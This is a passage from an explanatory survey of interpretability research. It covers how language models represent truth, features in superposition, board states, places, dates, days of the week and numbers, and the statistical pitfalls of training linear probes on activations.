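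Suppose each contribution has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others, and the sum also contains a constant component of length 1. The sum then has length 1 after a true pair and √5, or about 2.24, after a false one. The model normalizes the sum by dividing it by its length. This leaves the constant component at 1 after a true pair but shrinks it to about 0.45 after a false one, so a linear probe can tell them apart. Dividing by a smaller length also makes the scores for the next attribute more extreme, so the model assigns higher probability to its memorized facts when the preceding text has been true.

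Ravfogel and colleagues found the matching pattern when they trained all the parameters of a one-layer model. With ρ at 0.99, the model memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but a linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500. Probes succeeded on activations taken after the normalization step but did no better than guessing the majority class on those taken before it. Small multilayer transformers trained on simple English sentences also memorized first and formed a truth direction later.

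The researchers then tested Llama-3-8B, a larger model from 2024. Two false sentences before a factual prompt made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely than two true sentences did. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at layer 11 tended to restore some of that probability. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows that Llama computes truth by this cancellation. Ravfogel and colleagues describe their mechanism as probably one of several.

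"True" in the artificial text also means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject, so a model trained on a common misconception could treat it as true. The experiments don't explain why a single direction might cover both capitals and arithmetic, because the researchers trained the English models on one relation at a time.

### Final layer and middle layers

The proofs of Jiang and colleagues, like the mathematics of the causal inner product, cover only the final activation, but the clearest linear structure usually appears earlier in the model. In examples collected by Lee and colleagues, probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers, and probes for dates and locations stop improving about halfway through. One study of hallucination, refusal, sycophancy and other traits got its best results at layer 15 of 28. Researchers have found nonlinear arrangements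 most often in the last layer, where the theory most clearly predicts directions.

A plausible reason middle layers contain directions is that later layers can read them easily. Elhage, Hume and colleagues point out that a typical layer begins with a linear function, so one of its neurons can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step. A model that computes sentiment in layer 10 and needs it in layers 12 to 20 would benefit from storing it as a direction. By the last layer, only the effect on the next token matters, and the model may no longer need a separate record of sentiment. This would explain the pattern, but the usefulness of directions doesn't prove that training produces them.

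The exact solution of Yang and colleagues extends to hidden layers. In a deep linear network whose layers grow at matching rates, alignment either rises or falls steadily from its value in the inputs to its value in the last layer, so it can't peak in the middle. The middle-layer peak in language models must therefore involve something this theory leaves out. Lee and colleagues treat the cause of the peak as unsolved.

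### More features than dimensions

Superposition lets a model store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. If every feature needed its own perpendicular direction, a model with 4,096 dimensions could store only 4,096 features.

Three unit vectors in a plane, each at 120 degrees to the others, can represent three features. The dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two false readings are called interference, and a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs would remove them. If the first two features are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so applying the same neuron to each reading would still identify the right features, but at half strength. If all three are active, the vectors cancel and every reading is 0, which is why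 superposition depends on few features being active at once.

More dimensions make interference much smaller. The cosine between two random unit vectors in n dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n. For example, if two vectors each have 4,096 entries randomly set to 1/64 or −1/64, their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.016.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses a standard bound for random vectors. In d dimensions, the chance that a given pair has a cosine larger than μ in absolute value is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). For 10,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions, this gives at least an 87% chance that no pair exceeds 0.1. If the limit is 0.15, a billion vectors fit with a probability of about 99%. For a given limit, the number of vectors that fit grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

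However, interference adds up when many features are active. Suppose 100 features are active with strength 1 and we read a feature that is absent. The reading is the sum of 100 small cosines, each about 1/64 in size. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, leaving about √100/64, or 0.16. If they all had the same sign, the sum would be about 1.6, which is more than the reading of 1 that a present feature would give without interference.

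### Storing features and decoding them

Garg and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of feature vectors,

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is the vector that stores it. Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with h is within some error ε of zᵢ.

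Features can be stored linearly without being linearly accessible. In the 120-degree example, the activation for the first feature alone is a₁. A decoder that picks the combination with the smallest total strength recovers the feature values 1, 0 and 0 exactly, because the alternative, −a₂ − a₃, has twice the total strength. No set of linear probes can recover all three features exactly, because the features vary independently and the activation has only two dimensions.

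The difference grows with the number of active features. Suppose there are m features, of which at most k are active at once. Leaving out constant factors, the number of dimensions needed is:

| Decoding method | Enough | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear search for a sparse combination | k log(m/k) | |
| Linear probes | k² log m | (k²/log k) log(m/k) |

The first result is a classical one from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. Garg and colleagues prove the two bounds for linear probes. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed for the nonlinear search but roughly quadruples them for linear probes. In both cases, greatly increasing the total number of features, m, requires few additional dimensions, because m appears only inside a logarithm.

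The k² comes from guarding against the worst case, in which all k interference terms have the same sign. Each term must then be smaller than ε/k to keep the total below ε. Fitting m random directions with cosines below μ takes about (log m)/μ² dimensions, and substituting ε/k for μ gives k² (log m)/ε². The lower bound shows that choosing the directions more cleverly can't remove most of this requirement. Adding a constant and a simple nonlinearity to each probe doesn't help much either.

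These guarantees are modest at the size of a real model. With 4,096 dimensions, an allowed error of 0.5 and random directions, the formula covers a million features only if no more than four are active at once. Interference is typically much lower than the worst case, as the figure of 0.16 for 100 active features suggests. But features in real text do not occur at random, so a model's interference could lie anywhere between the typical and worst cases. The bounds also apply only to what a layer could hold, so they don't show that training finds such an arrangement. Sparse autoencoders are one attempt to recover the stored features from a trained model.

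Features can be readable without having nearly perpendicular directions, because each probe vector only has to be nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' storage vectors, as in the two-number example of gender and capital letters. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the storage vectors point in almost the same direction and each probe is almost perpendicular to its own storage vector, yet every feature remains readable. This construction needs long vectors. If all storage and probe vectors have lengths close to 1 and the decoding error is small, each probe must point nearly the same way as its storage vector, and different features must have nearly perpendicular directions.

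## Probes trained with labels and what they have found

Calculations about superposition give limits on what a layer could store. Researchers most often find out what a particular layer actually stores by training a probe on texts with known answers and testing it on new texts.

### From a list of names to a fitted probe

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used this procedure to look for a map of the world inside the Llama-2 family of models. They collected 39,585 place names, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", with the latitude and longitude of each. They then ran every name through the model and saved the residual stream at each layer for the last token of the name, because the model has not processed the full name before then.

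A probe can give misleading results if it reads the wrong token. About a quarter of the names ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", so a probe at the last token might have detected only the word "Iowa". The researchers changed these names to the form "Iowa's Dallas County".

For one layer, the result is a matrix A with a row for each place and a column for each number in the activation. A second matrix, Y, holds the coordinates. Ridge regression chooses the weights W that minimize

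‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

which gives W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY. The first term is the squared error, and the second penalizes large weights. Without the penalty, a probe with thousands of weights could fit accidents of the training data. Gurnee and Tegmark set λ by cross-validation, which means fitting the probe on part of the training data and checking it on the rest. A researcher who also wants to pick the best layer needs separate data for that choice, since the best test score out of dozens of layers is partly luck.

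The test data must not contain near-copies of the training data. For places in New York City, the researchers kept all the buildings of one complex, such as LaGuardia Airport, together in either the training data or the test data. They did the same with each artist's songs.

Even a clean held-out test set shares the quirks of its dataset, so a probe should also be tested on a different dataset. In *How High Is 0.6?* (separate from the superposition work of Garg, Kleinberg and Peng), Pranjal Garg (2026) trained classifiers on the wording of statements alone, without any activations. These classifiers reached 97–99% accuracy on true and false comparisons of numbers. A classifier trained on those comparisons scored 49% on statements about Spanish words, whereas published activation probes scored 97% on the same transfer.

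### Three formulas for the direction

For a yes-or-no feature, let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations of the positive and negative examples. The difference of means is

w = μ₁ − μ₀.

Linear discriminant analysis corrects it for the way activations vary within each class:

w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where S is the average of the two classes' covariance matrices. Logistic regression instead models the probability of a positive example as

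p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

and chooses w and b to minimize

−Σ [y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h))] + λ‖w‖²,

where y is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones.

The difference of means and linear discriminant analysis agree if activations within each class vary equally in every direction. Otherwise they can differ a lot. In the earlier example, h = (c + s, s), where c tracks gender and s tracks capital letters. Suppose c is 1 or −1, s varies normally with variance 1, and both numbers have independent noise with variance 0.1. The difference of means is (2, 0). Classifying along it gives the wrong gender 17% of the time, because s also changes the first number. The within-class covariance matrix S has rows (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1), so linear discriminant analysis gives a multiple of (1.1, −1). This subtracts most of s and cuts the error rate to about 1%.

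With plenty of data of this kind, logistic regression finds nearly the same direction as linear discriminant analysis. The two methods find different directions when a class contains extreme examples. An activation far from the boundary on the correct side shifts the class average and covariance that linear discriminant analysis uses, but it hardly affects the logistic loss, which depends mostly on examples near the boundary.

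Small datasets cause a different problem. With 500 texts and 4,096 numbers per activation, S has no inverse, and some set of weights will normally separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Logistic regression then needs a penalty to have a finite solution. If the penalty is very strong and the classes are equal in size, the probe's direction approaches the difference of means. The direction of a probe trained on a few hundred examples therefore depends partly on the penalty strength, λ, that the researcher chooses.

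### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe that can fit random labels might be learning the task rather than reading an answer that the model has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. Their main task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be labeled an adverb in every sentence. Because these labels don't depend on grammar, the probe has to memorize which label goes with which word.

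Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose a test text has 100 words, 90 of which appeared in the training data. A probe that only memorizes words could get 90 control labels right and perhaps 88 real ones, since words like "love" are sometimes nouns and sometimes verbs. Its selectivity would be −2 points. Another probe gets 95 real labels and 40 control labels right, for a selectivity of 55 points. Their real scores differ by only seven points, but the second probe's score is much better evidence about the model.

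Hewitt and Liang found that probes with almost identical accuracy differed in just this way:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger MLP was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe but memorized far more. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's inputs during training to limit it, did little to help. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes the current word easier to identify.

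*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues that control tasks are a poor match for real language because the best model for one is a pure memorizer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one method scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although the paper's other tests suggested that this method was the least prone to learning the task itself. An activation contains information about the current word, so control accuracy may partly reflect the model rather than the probe. As an alternative, *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. This measure reflects both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it.

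Activations cannot contain more information about a property than the input text does, and a powerful enough classifier could often work out the property from the text. Finding the information in the activations therefore means little. But a linear probe can show that the model has made the information easy to read.

### Correlated cues and unused information

High selectivity helps rule out memorization, but a highly selective probe can still pick up a correlated property. For example, a probe trained to detect language might detect gender instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property the probe was trained to detect.

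A researcher who knows what such a cue is can design a control for it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning will help it recover the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the paper trains control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, both models from 2024. Position alone can't explain this gap, but another cue that varies among activations at the same position could.

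Garg's approach is to ask how well a classifier can do from a simple description of the input, such as its letter sequences. He calls this score the floor. If the best possible score is 1, the share of the remaining room that a probe covers is

(probe score − floor) / (1 − floor).

A probe that scores 0.9 covers 80% of the distance from a floor of 0.5 to a perfect score of 1.0, but it is no improvement on a floor of 0.9. Floors are only estimates, since a better text classifier could raise them.

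None of these checks establishes that the model uses the information. Testing for use still requires changing the activations.

### The Othello board

Othello-GPT is a good test of probing because researchers can compute the right answer exactly. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. The list of moves shows who placed each disc but not its current color, which may have changed several times.

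Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model had eight layers and 512-dimensional activations, and each of its 60 tokens stood for a square on the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. Memorizing games can't explain this, because Othello has four possible opening moves, and a version trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of them still made illegal predictions just 0.02% of the time on ordinary games.

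Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes' error rate never fell below 20%. Linear probes on a network with random weights had error rates of 27–29%, so training the network improved the result only a little. Nonlinear probes got down to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the random one. The researchers concluded that the model represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

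Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the labels. Instead of black and white, they used "mine" for discs of the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's:

| Probe | Accuracy at the lowest layer | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white or empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear: black, white or empty | 63.4% | 98.7% |
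| Linear: mine, yours or empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The linear probe fails because a disc's color depends on the product of two features. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc is black exactly when m × t = 1. Suppose a linear probe computes the score w₁m + w₂t + b, which must be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0, and adding them gives b > 0. The two white cases require w₁ − w₂ + b < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, and adding them gives b < 0. No linear probe can therefore classify all four cases correctly, even though m and t are each perfectly readable.

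The failed probe could still recognize empty squares. If half the squares are empty and the probe guesses the color of every disc, it scores about 75%, close to the actual result. Garg's text-only check is consistent with this. Labeling each disc by who placed it, and ignoring every flip, gives 80% accuracy for black, white and empty, which is better than his linear probe's 74%. With mine-yours labels, the same check gives 81% and the linear probe reaches 99%, so the probe must capture the effects of the flips.

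Nanda and colleagues call the original choice of labels a case of "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white seem natural to a person looking at the board, but a model that predicts legal moves for both players can use the same rules every turn if it stores discs as mine or yours. A linear probe can therefore score poorly because the researcher chose the wrong feature, rather than because the model stores information nonlinearly.

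This lesson can be taken too far, because one could rescue any failed linear probe by defining a new feature as whatever the nonlinear probe outputs. The mine-yours feature is more convincing because it has a simple definition that fits the task, and because adding the probe's directions to the activations changed the model's moves to suit the altered board. Even so, the board may not explain every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the model often computed the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the probes needed to recover the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may also use simpler rules late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves.

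### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes predicted continuous quantities rather than categories. Besides the world map, they tested the locations of places in the United States and New York City, the death years of historical figures, the release dates of songs, films and books, and the publication dates of *New York Times* headlines. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average. The last column of the table gives Garg's floors, which use only the letter sequences in each name or headline.

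| Dataset | Entries | R², Llama-2-7B | R², Llama-2-70B | Text-only floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The spelling of a place's name alone predicts a surprising amount about where the place is, scoring 0.61 for world places. The larger model's probe scores 0.91, which covers 77% of the gap between that floor and a perfect score of 1. But for New York City, the smaller model's probe does worse than spelling alone, and the larger model's score is within the floor's margin of error. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that very large models might form detailed maps of individual cities, because the largest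 model had the best relative performance on New York City. Garg points out that a larger model might also just make better use of borough names and street numbers.

Replacing the linear probes with MLPs of 256 neurons never raised R² by more than about 0.02, and often lowered it, so the linear probes captured nearly everything these nonlinear probes could find. Asking the model for a place's latitude and longitude before giving the name made little difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes perform worse than the researchers expected. For headlines, probes worked better on a period added at the end than on the last word, which suggests that the model collects information about the sentence at the period.

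A probe can predict the coordinates of places with a good R² even if the model has no map of them. Suppose the model stores only which country each place is in, with one direction per country. A probe could learn from its training labels to give the France direction a latitude of 47, the Norway direction a latitude of 62, and so on, and it would place everything near the middle of the right country.

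Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out whole countries when training the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random predictions would give an error of 0.5. For Llama-2-70B, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from other countries, but at the wrong coordinates. This is some evidence for a map, though the researchers note that a hierarchy of regions larger than countries could produce the same pattern. In New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from chance.

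The probes generalized better for dates, where leaving an entire century of historical figures out of training raised the error only from 0.115 to 0.119. Fixing the value of one date-sensitive neuron in Llama-2-7B also changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book, which suggests that the model uses this information.

Garg used the published scores for Llama-2 and reran one of its probes, which scored 0.218 compared with the original 0.219. His check makes the 2023 results easier to interpret, but it doesn't show whether newer models have the city maps that Llama-2 seems to lack.

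### Sentiment, politics and facts about the user

Researchers have found linear readouts for more abstract properties too. In one result that Lee and colleagues collect, Tigges and colleagues (2024) found a linear representation of sentiment in movie reviews in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models. These models are transformers, so linear representations of sentiment occur in transformers as well as in the older recurrent design that contained the sentiment neuron. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a linear representation of liberal and conservative perspectives in the middle layers of 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Vicuna. Agarwal, Navani and Barez (2025) studied model behavior and found directions for hallucination, persuasion, pessimism, refusal, sycophancy and truthfulness in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B.

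*Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites the political result as a sign that ideology is an internal geometric structure rather than a surface pattern in the text. A linear probe can't establish that by itself, because word choice often reveals a political writer's side, as with "death tax" and "estate tax", two names for the same tax. The probe would have to outperform a classifier given only the words, or still work on texts that lack such words.

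Chen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. The probes they used to read these attributes were 94–98% accurate. Garg trained classifiers on the words of the same conversations and got 92–98%, so the probes' accuracy is not strong evidence by itself that the model represents these facts about the user.

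GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat generated the conversations by playing users with assigned attributes, and they wrote those attributes into what the users said. Some of the cues were specific to the model playing the user. When Garg trained his word classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users, but testing this would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the users' attributes.

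## Structure that needs more than one direction

A place has a latitude and a longitude, so Gurnee and Tegmark's world map needed two directions. This fits the linear representation hypothesis well enough, because latitude and longitude can count as two features with one direction each. The day of the week is harder to split into separate features. If a model stored it along a single direction, with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6, those two neighboring days would be at opposite ends of the line. A circle can place each day next to the days before and after it, but it needs two dimensions.

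Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) define when a feature needs more than one dimension in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude roughly do, or into parts that are never active together, like separate directions for different breeds of dog. Days of the week arranged on a circle don't split in either way. If Monday is at (1, 0), a first coordinate of 1 means the second must be 0, so the coordinates aren't independent. Most days also have two nonzero coordinates, so both coordinates are often active together.

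### Days and months on a circle

Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, whose training favors describing each activation with few dictionary directions. If an autoencoder represented a circle with two directions that span its plane, both would have to be active for most points on the circle. The autoencoder should therefore learn many directions spread around the circle instead, and these will have high cosine similarities with one another. The researchers grouped similar dictionary directions into clusters, reconstructed the activations from one cluster at a time, and examined the principal components of each reconstruction.

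In GPT-2 small, this produced circles on which the days of the week and the months of the year appeared in calendar order. The researchers picked out these clusters by eye, but an automatic score for irreducibility also ranked them 9th and 28th out of 1,000. Mistral 7B, a larger model from 2023, had similar circles.

To see whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 day questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

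A circle turns this kind of addition into rotation. Number the days from Monday = 0, and place day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)).

Friday is day 4, so it lies 4/7 of a turn from Monday, at about (−0.90, −0.43). Adding four days means rotating by another 4/7 of a turn. A rotation by an angle θ takes (x, y) to

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ),

which here gives about (0.62, 0.78). This is the point for Tuesday, 1/7 of a turn from Monday, because 8/7 of a turn is one full turn plus 1/7. On a line, 4 + 4 would give 8, and the model would need an extra step to subtract 7.

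For the intervention, the researchers fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the activations to the points on this circle. They then moved the activation for one day to the point for another day, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers of both larger models, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. When they moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

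This is good evidence that the models read the starting day from the circle, but it doesn't show that they add the days by rotating it. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites Feucht et al. (2026) as showing that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for its calculation.

### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

If the circle represents time continuously, a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday should represent a time between the two days. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday.

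Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that they represent time. Clock times caused shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts about as large as those for clock times. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the day's activation halfway to a neighboring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along a direction outside the circle's plane made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

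The points between days don't seem to represent uncertainty either. For sentences like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved toward the center of the circle as the two days became more equally likely, but stayed at roughly the angle of one of them.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Small changes to the activation had much less effect near the seven days than between them, which fits this view, but the researchers caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model normally produces. Days are also a discrete concept, so the result doesn't establish whether the same is true of continuous quantities like color. It does show that a smooth curve through a few averages can pass through regions where the model stores nothing.

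### A helix for numbers

Numbers have an order, like years, but their last digits repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They modeled the activation for a number a as a linear combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the pair

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. Here several circles share the same line, so the researchers call the shape a generalized helix.

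The sum 27 + 35 shows how circles with different periods complement each other. On the circle with period 10, 27 lies at 7/10 of a turn and 35 at 5/10. Together they make 12/10, the same position as 2/10, so the last digit is 2. On the circle with period 100, the sum lies at 62/100 of a turn. This position is enough to identify the answer in principle, but 61 and 62 are only 3.6 degrees apart on this circle, compared with 36 degrees on the circle with period 10. A small error that confuses 61 with 62 on the circle with period 100 therefore need not change the last digit on the circle with period 10.

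Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that attention heads in GPT-J, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the two helices to the last token. In their account, MLPs in layers 14–18 then combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert this helix into scores for the possible answers.

To test whether the helix carries the information the model needs, they gave the model a problem with the wrong first number. They then replaced that number's activation with either the true activation for the right number or an approximation of it, and measured how much the correct answer's logit rose:

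| Task | Entire activation | Helix | Top nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix preserved more of the effect than the nine directions along which the activations vary most. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility doesn't explain the result. The helix did worse on multiplication and division, which suggests that the models also represent numbers in other ways. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), whom Kantamneni and Tegmark cite, argue for a rival account of the calculation, in which models use many separate heuristics in particular neurons rather than one algorithm. The patching results in the table are about how the models represent numbers, so they can't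 show which account is right.

### Why a representation might curve

GPT-2 small represents the years of the twentieth century along a curve that bends through several dimensions, although a straight line would be enough to represent them. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) suggests that the bending makes more information available to linear readouts.

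Suppose a model stores a year as a single number z, which runs from 0 for 1900 to 1 for 1999. A linear readout can only rise or fall steadily with z, so it cannot pick out the middle of the century. If the model stores the pair (z, z²) instead, the years lie on a parabola, and the weighted sum z − z² is highest at z = 0.5 and falls off on both sides. A neuron in the next layer could use that sum to respond only to years around 1950. A curve in more dimensions allows more such readouts.

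Modell and colleagues also propose a general account of representation manifolds, which are curves, loops and surfaces on which a model places the values of a feature. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between any two, such as years and the number of years separating them. They first assume that the values correspond one to one, and continuously, with the points on the manifold. The manifold then has the same basic shape as the feature, so a cycle of dates should form a loop and a span of years a curve with two ends.

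The second assumption is that the representations have length 1 and that the cosine similarity of two values a small distance d apart is about 1 − cd², for some constant c. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, which is about 2cd² here, so the vectors are about √(2c) × d apart. Adding up many short steps shows that the length of any path along the manifold is √(2c) times the matching distance in the feature. The straight-line distance between two remote points doesn't follow this rule, because the line cuts across the manifold's bends.

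The order of the years along the curve in GPT-2 small matched their true order almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99, which supported the first assumption. But distances along the curve did not match the number of years between them, because recent years were too far apart. The fit was very good, with a correlation of 0.99, when the researchers measured time as the logarithm of 2019 minus the year (GPT-2 came out in 2019). On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. They adopted this scale after the simpler one failed, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Their other examples, dates of the year and colors, come from an OpenAI text-embedding model, not from the activations of a model that generates text.

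### Beliefs about a distribution

A point between two averages should have a meaning, even though a point between two weekdays seems to have none. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve with a certain mean and standard deviation). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. Sarfati and colleagues describe this as a posterior belief, meaning an estimate that the model has updated on the evidence in the prompt, not a belief that some statement is true.

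When the mean varied from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the activations traced a smooth curve. They traced another when only the standard deviation varied. Linear probes could distinguish nine values of the mean with 87% accuracy at the lowest layer and 99% at the highest. However, a probe trained to distinguish 300 from 350 worked only for nearby pairs of means, and its accuracy fell as the pairs moved further away. The direction that best indicates a rising mean therefore changes along the curve.

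This matters for steering because a straight line between two activations can miss the ones in between. Suppose the activations for means of 300, 500 and 700 were (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The midpoint between the first and last is (0, 0), which isn't the activation for 500. In the experiment, adding half the difference of means to activations for 300 moved the model's predictions toward 500 but spread them far too widely. Moving the activations along a curve fitted through the class averages shifted the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

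The model's own predictions also became much wider when the source of the numbers switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through a list, and they took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The wide spread under straight-line steering therefore does not necessarily mean that steering breaks the model. A midpoint between two beliefs may be closer to uncertainty than to a confident belief in the value between them.

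To fit the curve, Sarfati and colleagues needed examples for every value of the mean, which they could generate in this experiment. They acknowledge that continuous scales of this kind are harder to identify in ordinary language.

### Categories and hierarchies

Categories like mammal, bird and fish have no natural order, so neither a line nor a circle suits them. In the 2025 extension of their theory, Park, Choe and colleagues represent each category in such a set as a corner of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. According to the summary of their work in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), the polytope is typically a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a triangular pyramid for four.

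A small example shows how a simplex can fit into a hierarchy:

| Concept | Vector |
|---|---|
| mammal | (1, 1, 0) |
| bird | (1, −0.5, 0.87) |
| fish | (1, −0.5, −0.87) |

The first number is 1 for every kind of animal, so a readout for "animal" can use that number alone. The step from mammal to bird is (0, −1.5, 0.87), which is perpendicular to the animal direction (1, 0, 0). Moving from one kind of animal to another therefore does not change the "animal" reading.

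Much of this structure appears by default in high-dimensional space. Any three points that aren't on one line form a triangle, and four random points in a space of thousands of dimensions almost certainly form a pyramid. The perpendicular steps are also weak evidence, since Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues found them for made-up categories too. A hierarchy that predicts something about new examples would be better evidence.

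In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested this in the middle layers of four Llama and Qwen models. They used five domains: locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. For each level of each domain's hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the activation for a child, such as "Osaka", to the activation for its parent, "Japan". Running the map backward gave each parent a vector that should resemble its children's activations. For locations, they fitted the maps to Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

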